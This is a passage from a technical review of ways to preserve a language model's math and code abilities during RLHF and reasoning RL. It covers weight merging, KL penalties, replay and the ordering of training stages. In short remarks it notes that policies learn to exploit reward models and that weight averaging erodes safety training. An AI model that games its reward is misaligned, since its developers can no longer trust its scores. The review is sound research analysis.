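Setting α to zero removes the SFT delta and leaves only the random dropping of updates, which Lu and colleagues tested as a baseline called ChildTuning. On Qwen1.5-7B, ChildTuning scored 66.5 on math and 23.1 on code, while OnDARE scored 69.4 and 22.9. The delta seems to have helped preserve math in that model, although the smallest model did slightly better without it.

Online merging with OnTIES has its clearest advantage when the KL penalty is very weak. At DPO's usual β of 0.1, OnTIES and ordinary training had similar scores on Qwen1.5-7B. As β fell, the benchmark average held up much better with OnTIES. At β = 0.001, OnTIES scored above 6.9 on MT-Bench, about the same as the SFT model, while ordinary DPO had fallen to 6.25. Online merging may therefore be a useful safeguard when β is too low, but this test reported only averages, so it doesn't show that math or code accuracy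 would be preserved.

As the interval between merges grew from 5 to 200 steps, MT-Bench chat scores fell toward those of ordinary training, while benchmark averages changed less. The method also takes more memory, because it must store the delta for every parameter.

### WARP's three merging stages

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined three kinds of averaging in one RLHF procedure at Google DeepMind. Starting from an SFT version of Gemma 7B, each round has three stages:

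1. **Moving anchor.** Two policies train separately on the same prompts in different orders. Each has a KL penalty toward a moving average of its own weights, which moves 1% of the way toward the policy at every step.
2. **Spherical merge.** The program combines the changes from the two runs in a way that preserves their length.
3. **Interpolation toward the start.** The program averages the merged model with the round's starting model, usually keeping 30% of the merged change. The result is the starting point for the next round.

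With δ₁ and δ₂ as the two changes and Ω as the angle between them, an equal spherical merge is:

θ_start + [sin(Ω/2) / sin Ω] × (δ₁ + δ₂)

Ramé and colleagues found that the changes were nearly at right angles to each other, which makes the factor about 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a plain average. If each change has a length of 1, the plain average has a length of about 0.71, while the spherical merge keeps a length of 1.

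This makes sense if each run's change has a small part that both runs share and a much larger part that depends on prompt order. A spherical merge makes the shared part 1.41 times as large without increasing the total length, while a plain average leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the rest. Consistent with this, spherical merging gave higher rewards at a slightly higher KL divergence, and plain averaging mainly reduced the divergence.

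The third stage is the same averaging as before, and it reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. This is expected for any small change. In the two-answer example at β = 0.5, halving the change in the logits keeps about half the gain in reward but only a quarter of the KL divergence. The averaged models also had higher rewards than the original runs at the same divergence, which is more informative. Longer training followed by a smaller share also beat shorter training, as expected from the noise argument.

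Ramé and colleagues compared WARP's third-round model with Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 55.6 | 25.6 | 46.9 | 39.0 |
| WARP, third round | 66.8 | 31.0 | 50.0 | 45.4 |

The gain on GSM8K is much too large to be chance, while the gain on HumanEval is only about five problems. Gemma 7B 1.1 was neither WARP's starting model nor a model trained by ordinary RLHF with the same data and reward model. The table therefore shows that a model trained with WARP can be good at math and code, but not how much the merging contributed.

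Only the chat comparisons measure the later stages' effect separately from the moving anchor's. In ratings against Mixtral 8x7B, where 0.5 means "slightly better", a single policy with a moving anchor scored 0.07, the first-round WARP model 0.13 and the third-round model 0.18. Two further rounds brought no improvement. The third-round model took six RL runs and 46,000 training steps, about five times as many steps as the single policy, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

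### Mixing a chat model with its pretrained version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier tested averaging over a longer distance. They mixed finished chat models with their pretrained versions, so the change included SFT and all later training. They report mixtures that were more accurate than both parents, and for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, this is often true. Their results on the hardest MATH problems are quite different:

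| Model | Test | Pretrained | Half and half | 90% chat model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU-Pro | 42.4 | 44.1 | 41.4 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MATH, level 5 | 16.3 | 43.0 | 55.1 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MMLU-Pro | 49.4 | 51.9 | 49.8 | 47.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | MATH, level 5 | 24.9 | 52.6 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Pro | 43.6 | 45.5 | 45.0 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH, level 5 | 22.6 | 28.7 | 35.8 | 49.0 |
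| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 32.7 | 36.5 | 37.7 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH, level 5 | 5.9 | 11.5 | 15.3 | 19.9 |

Averaging the chat models equally with their pretrained versions lowered MATH accuracy by 8 to 20 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, even a mixture with 10% of the pretrained model lowered it by 13 points. The chat models had learned much of their measured math ability after pretraining, so moving back toward the pretrained weights removed it. A developer repairing math accuracy after RLHF should average with the SFT model, or with whichever earlier checkpoint was best at math.

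The study's main subject was calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Chat training had made the models badly overconfident. On MMLU-Pro, the average gap between Gemma-3-12B's confidence and its accuracy was 2 percentage points before chat training and 53 after it. Averaging the weights of the two versions equally reduced the gap to about 27 points.

Hu and colleagues think chat training moves the weights into a narrow region that fits the training data closely, and averaging helps by moving them back toward a broader one. They have no mathematical theory of why some averaged models outperform both of the original models, and the MATH results show that a broader region doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

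Averaging with a pretrained model can also weaken safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, adding 10% of the pretrained model lowered the safety score from 86.4 to 58.2 for Gemma-3-12B and from 82.8 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who checks the averaged model only for math, code and chat quality could miss this loss.

### Merging in recent model reports

Recent reports also describe merging at other stages of training, with mixed results. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports merging checkpoints from late in pretraining in several ways. No merged model was better in every respect, so the developers kept a single checkpoint.

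*ACLArena* (2026) covers models trained in stages on tasks such as web search, online shopping and following instructions. Merging the checkpoints in equal shares gave the highest average score, 31.6. Giving one checkpoint a larger share generally improved results on its speciality and weakened the others, and no set of shares did well on every task. A developer who tunes α on math and code together could face a similar trade-off if restoring one takes a larger share of the SFT model than restoring the other.

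*Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) describes a 15-billion-parameter reasoning model that ServiceNow trained with SFT and then RL with GRPO. To offset a slight drop in AIME math competition scores after RL, ServiceNow merged a checkpoint from before RL with two from the RL stage, in shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The rewards came from automatic checks of math answers, code tests, tool use and formatting, so the drop happened without a chat reward model.

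## Are the protections needed when the reward checks the answer?

A KL penalty matters much less when a program checks the answer, and many developers now train reasoning models without one. A verifiable reward removes most reward error, but the model can still forget skills that the training problems don't cover, and even solutions it found earlier in the same run. Replaying old solutions has protected math accuracy better than a KL penalty.

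### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied recipe for training reasoning models, removes the KL term from GRPO. It argues that RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its starting point, but learning to write long chains of reasoning moves the model a long way, so limiting the distance is unnecessary. The recipe also avoids reward models, because policies learn to exploit them, and instead gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for any other.

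This explains why a penalty might hinder reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the model keeps its other skills without one. Even so, *UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long answers, follows DAPO in dropping the penalty, and the main runs in *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a report on medical models, also leave it out.

The HuatuoGPT-3 developers tested a KL penalty in a pilot experiment that used RL to teach a model a made-up term. They applied the penalty in both the reward (coefficient 0.01) and the loss (0.001). The model's probability for the term still rose from about 0.1% to 96% within eight training steps. Weak penalties evidently don't prevent fast learning, at least with a training method designed to teach rare words.

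Other recent training runs keep the penalty, usually a weak one. NVIDIA's long run on math and code used a coefficient of 0.0001 with periodic resets. DeepSeek-V3.2's developers kept a corrected k3 penalty but varied its strength by domain, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

A bound on the KL divergence shows how loose these penalties are. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A policy identical to the reference model has no penalty, so the optimal policy's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference model, which is at most 1. The average KL divergence per answer is therefore at most 1/β, which is 1,000 at β = 0.001, 25 at β = 0.04 and 1 at β = 1.

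A policy can become correct with a KL divergence much smaller than 25. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the smallest divergence that makes the policy always right is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6. At β = 0.04 the penalty is 0.18, well below the reward of 1, so in theory it should hardly lower accuracy.

The KL penalty has lowered accuracy in practice, even when the reward checks the answer. In the math experiments of *PrAg-PO* (2026), raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.04 delayed the collapse of a long GRPO run but gave substantially lower accuracy. The penalty probably slows the search for the optimum. A policy improves by learning general habits, such as checking its work, which change many tokens unrelated to the final answer. Each changed token adds to the penalty before the habit has earned much reward. The smaller model in Ackermann and colleagues' GSM8K runs also did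 worse with the penalty when a program checked the answers.

The penalty can still protect abilities outside the training problems. *APO* (2025) describes RL on reasoning problems for a model that takes both images and text. Without a KL penalty, the model learned faster and did better on reasoning tests, but its accuracy on a visual math test declined later in training. With the penalty, accuracy rose more slowly but kept rising, and the model consistently did better on general benchmarks.

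### How one solution format crowds out the others

A correct-answer reward can also reduce the variety of a model's solutions. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied this by pretraining small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. It included three sets of solved problems in different formats: Python functions, code between special tags, and ordinary prose. The team then ran PPO on GSM8K with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

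A 150-million-parameter model switched almost entirely to Python functions during its first pass through the problems, when its accuracy also rose fastest. Its pass@64, the share of problems it solves at least once in 64 attempts, declined toward the end of training.

KL coefficients of 0 and 0.001 gave similar results with every mixture of pretraining data. With a stronger penalty of 0.01, the model kept some of its prose solutions. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as at 0.001, but its pass@64 stayed stable.

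The benefit follows from the formula for the optimal policy, in which equally rewarded answers keep their relative odds from the reference model. Suppose the starting model solves Natalia's problem in Python 30% of the time and in prose 30% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 40%. With a small β, the optimal policy uses each format half the time. With no penalty, any mix of the two earns the same reward, so which format remains depends on chance or a slight advantage on other problems.

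The formula also shows why a β of 0.001 made so little difference. Abandoning prose altogether adds ln 2 to the KL divergence, which raises the penalty by 0.0007 at β = 0.001 and by 0.007 at β = 0.01. If Python is even slightly more accurate on average, the gain in reward can easily exceed 0.0007.

A β of 0.01 did not preserve the other formats under GRPO. The team's software put the KL penalty in the reward for PPO but in the loss for GRPO, where it used the k3 estimator. Zhao and colleagues think this difference in placement explains why the higher coefficient affected GRPO less.

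PPO doesn't always favor the most accurate output format. In one experiment, the pretraining data contained eight copies of the tagged-code set instead of four. Overall accuracy fell during PPO because the model came to write almost only tagged code, although its Python functions had been more accurate at the start. The reward scored every answer correctly, so reward error can't explain the loss.

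*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar loss of variety in the simpler task of finding routes through a network. In a basic form of RL with a reward of 1 or 0, each round amounts to SFT on the policy's own correct answers. If five of eight sampled routes happen to pass through the same point, training makes such routes more likely, and the next round samples from the updated policy. Variety keeps shrinking even after every training answer is correct. Wang and colleagues showed that a KL penalty preserves variety but lowers accuracy somewhat. GRPO avoids part of the problem because it makes no update when all the answers in a group are correct.

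### When part of the reward ignores correctness

The effect of removing the KL penalty may depend on what the reward measures besides correctness. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B on math using GRPO, with and without a KL penalty of 0.001. They tried three rewards, including a basic one that gave 1 for a correct answer and another that also favoured shorter answers, with a weight of 0.05.

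The last version added a "self-aligned" reward with a weight of 0.2. This reward is the proportional drop in an answer's perplexity (a measure of how unexpected the text is to the model) when the question is included in the input. If perplexity falls from 4 without the question to 2 with it, the reward is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. This favours concise answers that use details from the question, whether or not they are correct.

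| Reward | MATH, with KL | MATH, no KL | Average of five math tests, with KL | Average, no KL | Tokens per answer, with KL | Tokens, no KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 67.31 | 68.31 | 53.37 | 53.97 | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and length | 66.51 | 67.13 | 52.64 | 52.82 | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned | 67.96 | 66.73 | 54.13 | 53.31 | 602 | 560 |

Removing the KL penalty raised average accuracy by 0.6 points with the basic reward, which includes a length term, and lowered it by 0.8 points with the self-aligned reward. Han and colleagues suggest that correctness dominates the basic reward, so the policy moves further toward accuracy without the penalty. They suggest that the self-aligned part dominates the other reward, so that policy moves further toward brevity.

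Chance could explain both changes, and Han and colleagues call the gaps relatively small. The five tests have 933 to 5,000 problems each, so the difference between two averages has a standard error of nearly 0.6 points. Results would also vary between training runs.

The self-aligned part of the reward can dominate even at a weight of 0.2. It can change the total by at most 0.4, so a correct answer always outscores a wrong one. But GRPO compares answers to the same problem, and if all eight are correct, the correctness rewards cancel and only the self-aligned differences remain. This happens in 43% of groups for a problem that the policy solves 90% of the time, so much of the training on easy problems is about brevity.

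A larger experiment gives clearer evidence that training on a reward that ignores correctness can reduce accuracy. When Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the self-aligned reward alone, its average accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0%, and its answers shrank from 765 tokens to 84. Training on the basic correctness reward instead raised accuracy to 69.1%. The team's standard settings included the KL penalty of 0.001, which was evidently far too weak to prevent the collapse.

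Code experiments had similar results. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) covers rewards based on how certain a model is of its own answers. With a 1.5B model, a KL penalty of 0.005 delayed training collapse but didn't prevent it. With a 7B coding model, the benefits were moderate, and the penalty did little to improve final accuracy.

Chat reward models fall between the two extremes because their scores only partly track correctness. The success of math RL without a KL penalty is therefore not a reason to drop the penalty from RLHF. Coefficients common in reasoning runs, such as 0.001, may also be much too weak for a chat reward model, depending on the scale of its scores.

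### Why RL forgets less than supervised training

RL with a correct-answer reward disturbs other abilities less than supervised training does, even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, some with SFT and others with GRPO and no KL penalty. They then tested the models on six older benchmarks, including HumanEval and MMLU.

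As accuracy on the new task improved, the GRPO models' scores on the older benchmarks hardly changed, while the SFT models' scores fell. The difference was largest after math training, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop on the older benchmarks. The main charts combine these benchmarks into a single score, so they don't show how code accuracy changed.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that drift on the new task, measured by KL(π_0 ‖ π), predicted forgetting better than the other measurements they tried. The R² of 0.96 mentioned earlier comes from a toy experiment in which a three-layer network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and gradually forgot how to classify pictures of clothing. For the language models, R² was 0.71, which is still strong but leaves more than a quarter of the variation unexplained.

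In the toy experiment, KL divergence measured in the direction the usual penalty uses, KL(π ‖ π_0), predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. Measures of how much the weights had changed were worse predictors, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, so a small change in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities.

Natalia's problem illustrates why RL changes the model less than SFT does. In the earlier example, the starting model solved it step by step 40% of the time and in one line 20% of the time. If RL strengthens both solutions in proportion until the model is always right, the new policy has a KL divergence of 0.51 from the starting model. SFT on a textbook that contains only one-line solutions pushes the model toward giving them every time. That policy is also always right, but its divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.61.

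Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward reaches the always-correct policy closest to its starting point. Real runs can drift further, as in the *Echo Chamber* experiments, where whole output formats disappeared.

The toy experiment also separated the effect of drift from that of the algorithm. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many labelings were correct. The team calculated the correct labels closest to the network's original predictions and used them for SFT. This caused even less forgetting than RL, so forgetting depended on how far the network's outputs moved, not on whether the algorithm was RL or SFT.

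RL seems to stay close to its starting point because it samples answers from the current policy. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the policy's own correct answers drifted about as little as GRPO. SimPO, which used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, drifted about as much as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test DPO, but it also usually trains on fixed pairs, so it may share this weakness. That would fit with Ivison and colleagues' comparison, in which DPO scored lower than PPO on math and code.

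Their result applies less well to RLHF. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer already gets the maximum score, so training puts little pressure on the policy to keep changing. A chat reward model can usually give a higher score to a slightly different answer. Sampling from the current policy still makes the drift gradual, but it doesn't limit how far the policy eventually drifts.

### Solutions gained and lost in the same run

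Forgetting can affect the training task itself. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, tracked accuracy on individual problems during RL with verifiable rewards. They defined the unrecovered loss on a problem as how far the model's current accuracy falls below its best accuracy at any earlier checkpoint.

On competition math, Qwen3-8B-Base's average accuracy rose from 23.7% to 34.4%, a gain of 10.7 points. If accuracy on every problem had stayed at its best level, the gain would have been 28.2 points, so 17.5 points were lost and not recovered. Some of this loss may be noise, since the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. After correcting for this, the team still found substantial forgetting on math training problems, but little on code ones.

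The training prompts don't change during such a run, but the policy's answers determine which prompts it learns from. GRPO learns from a problem only when the group of sampled answers includes both correct and incorrect ones. If accuracy on a problem drops to 1%, a group of eight has no correct answer 92% of the time. The problem then provides almost no training signal, and the policy may never relearn how to solve it.

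To test whether the order of training matters, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT. They trained some models on the answers in their original order and others on the answers in shuffled order. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on code, the original order led to a loss of 12.4 points and a final accuracy of 53.2%, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% for the shuffled order.

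A developer can't shuffle answers that the policy hasn't written yet, but can replay old ones. Shen and colleagues' method works as follows:

1. The program stores every correct answer that the policy produces.
2. At each step, it draws some stored answers, favouring problems that the policy has recently found hard and has not just replayed.
3. It adds their average log likelihood per token, multiplied by 0.1, to the GRPO objective.

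This resembles PPO-ptx, except that the old text consists of the policy's own verified solutions. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Model and task | One attempt: start | Ordinary RL | RL with replay | 64 attempts: start | Ordinary RL | RL with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, math | 15.5 | 23.1 | 25.5 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, math | 12.3 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
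| Qwen3-8B-Base, math | 23.7 | 34.4 | 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, code | 42.4 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, code | 23.8 | 60.5 | 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, code | 32.2 | 63.0 | 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 |

Ordinary RL improved single-attempt accuracy but lowered pass@64 for every model, so the trained models could no longer solve some problems that the starting models occasionally solved. Replay prevented most of that loss. It had a smaller effect on single-attempt accuracy, except in the largest model, where it had a 6.9-point advantage.

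Shen and colleagues also tried KL penalties of 0.001 and 0.01, with the starting model as the reference. On math, both penalties reduced the gains but left more unrecovered loss than replay, and neither matched replay at one attempt or at 64. On code, the stronger penalty preserved most of the pass@64 score but sharply limited the improvement. The starting models could already solve 81% to 86% of the code problems in 64 attempts, so staying close to them preserved a lot, whereas they had more left to learn on math.

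An anchor to the starting model can't protect an ability that the starting model lacks. Suppose the starting model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, training raises this to 60%, and later updates lower it to 30%. If we count only whether the answer is right, the KL divergence from the starting model is 1.14 at 60% and 0.32 at 30%. The penalty shrinks as the policy forgets, so it favors forgetting. Replaying a stored solution raises accuracy again.

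*ARMOR* (2026) tested anchoring to a later checkpoint, which has already learned the new skills, on competition math. Training resumed from the best checkpoint before accuracy began to decline, with that checkpoint as the reference. Penalties of up to 0.1 failed to make training both stable and effective, and a penalty of 1 stopped progress. Even with a good checkpoint as the reference, the penalty limits the changes the model needs to make to keep learning.

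Replay also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. At the two highest rates Shen and colleagues tested on math, ordinary RL collapsed and a KL penalty didn't reliably prevent it, but runs with replay kept improving. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters and replayed solutions to the same tasks the models were being trained on. They don't show whether replay protects other abilities, such as coding when a model is trained on math.

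### Combining chat and verifiable rewards

Developers who want both chat quality and accuracy can add the two kinds of reward together or train on them in sequence.

Adding a bonus for correct answers to the chat reward can correct its errors directly. In the earlier two-answer example, the chat reward model scored the wrong answer 0.5 higher, and at β = 0.5 the probability of the correct answer fell from 60% to 36%. With a bonus of 1, the correct answer leads by 0.5 and its probability rises to 80%. The bonus has to be larger than the chat reward model's errors, so limiting the range of the chat scores helps. The bonus also works only on prompts with an answer key or tests. On all other prompts, the chat score is still the only reward, and those updates can still cause forgetting.

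The order of training stages matters. Tulu 3's developers put preference training first and verifiable rewards last. For the 8B model, preference training with DPO improved math and slightly lowered the HumanEval score. The final stage used PPO with a KL penalty and rewarded the model for correct math answers and for following instructions that a program could check. It raised GSM8K accuracy from 84.3% to 87.6% and MATH accuracy from 42.0% to 43.7%. HumanEval stayed at 83.9%. The verifiable rewards didn't cover code, so nothing in the final stage directly targeted the earlier drop in HumanEval.

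Putting chat training last is riskier, because no later stage can repair the damage. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* used this order, and math accuracy dropped sharply without protection. One protection it tested, which in effect replayed the math-trained model's correct solutions during chat training, prevented 78% of the loss for the 0.6B model, 73% for the 1.7B and 45% for the 4B. Stored solutions can therefore protect math accuracy from a chat reward model, as well as from forgetting within a math run.

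Using only verifiable rewards doesn't always remove the need for protection either, since ServiceNow still merged checkpoints after its RL for Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker.

Developers can also avoid sharp boundaries between stages. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat correct answers from RL as one more kind of training text. If two of eight sampled answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer gets a weight of 8/2, or 4, and each wrong answer gets zero. Training can then use the same likelihood loss for weighted answers, pretraining text and worked solutions, mixed in any proportion.

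They tested this by training a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on reasoning puzzles. They added worked solutions to the mix late in pretraining and kept them in it throughout RL. For the same total computation, the mixed runs reached higher accuracy than runs with separate stages and solved more puzzles when allowed 16 attempts. The rewards came from checking the answers. With a chat reward model, the same method would train the policy on whatever the reward model scored highly, including responses it scored highly by mistake.
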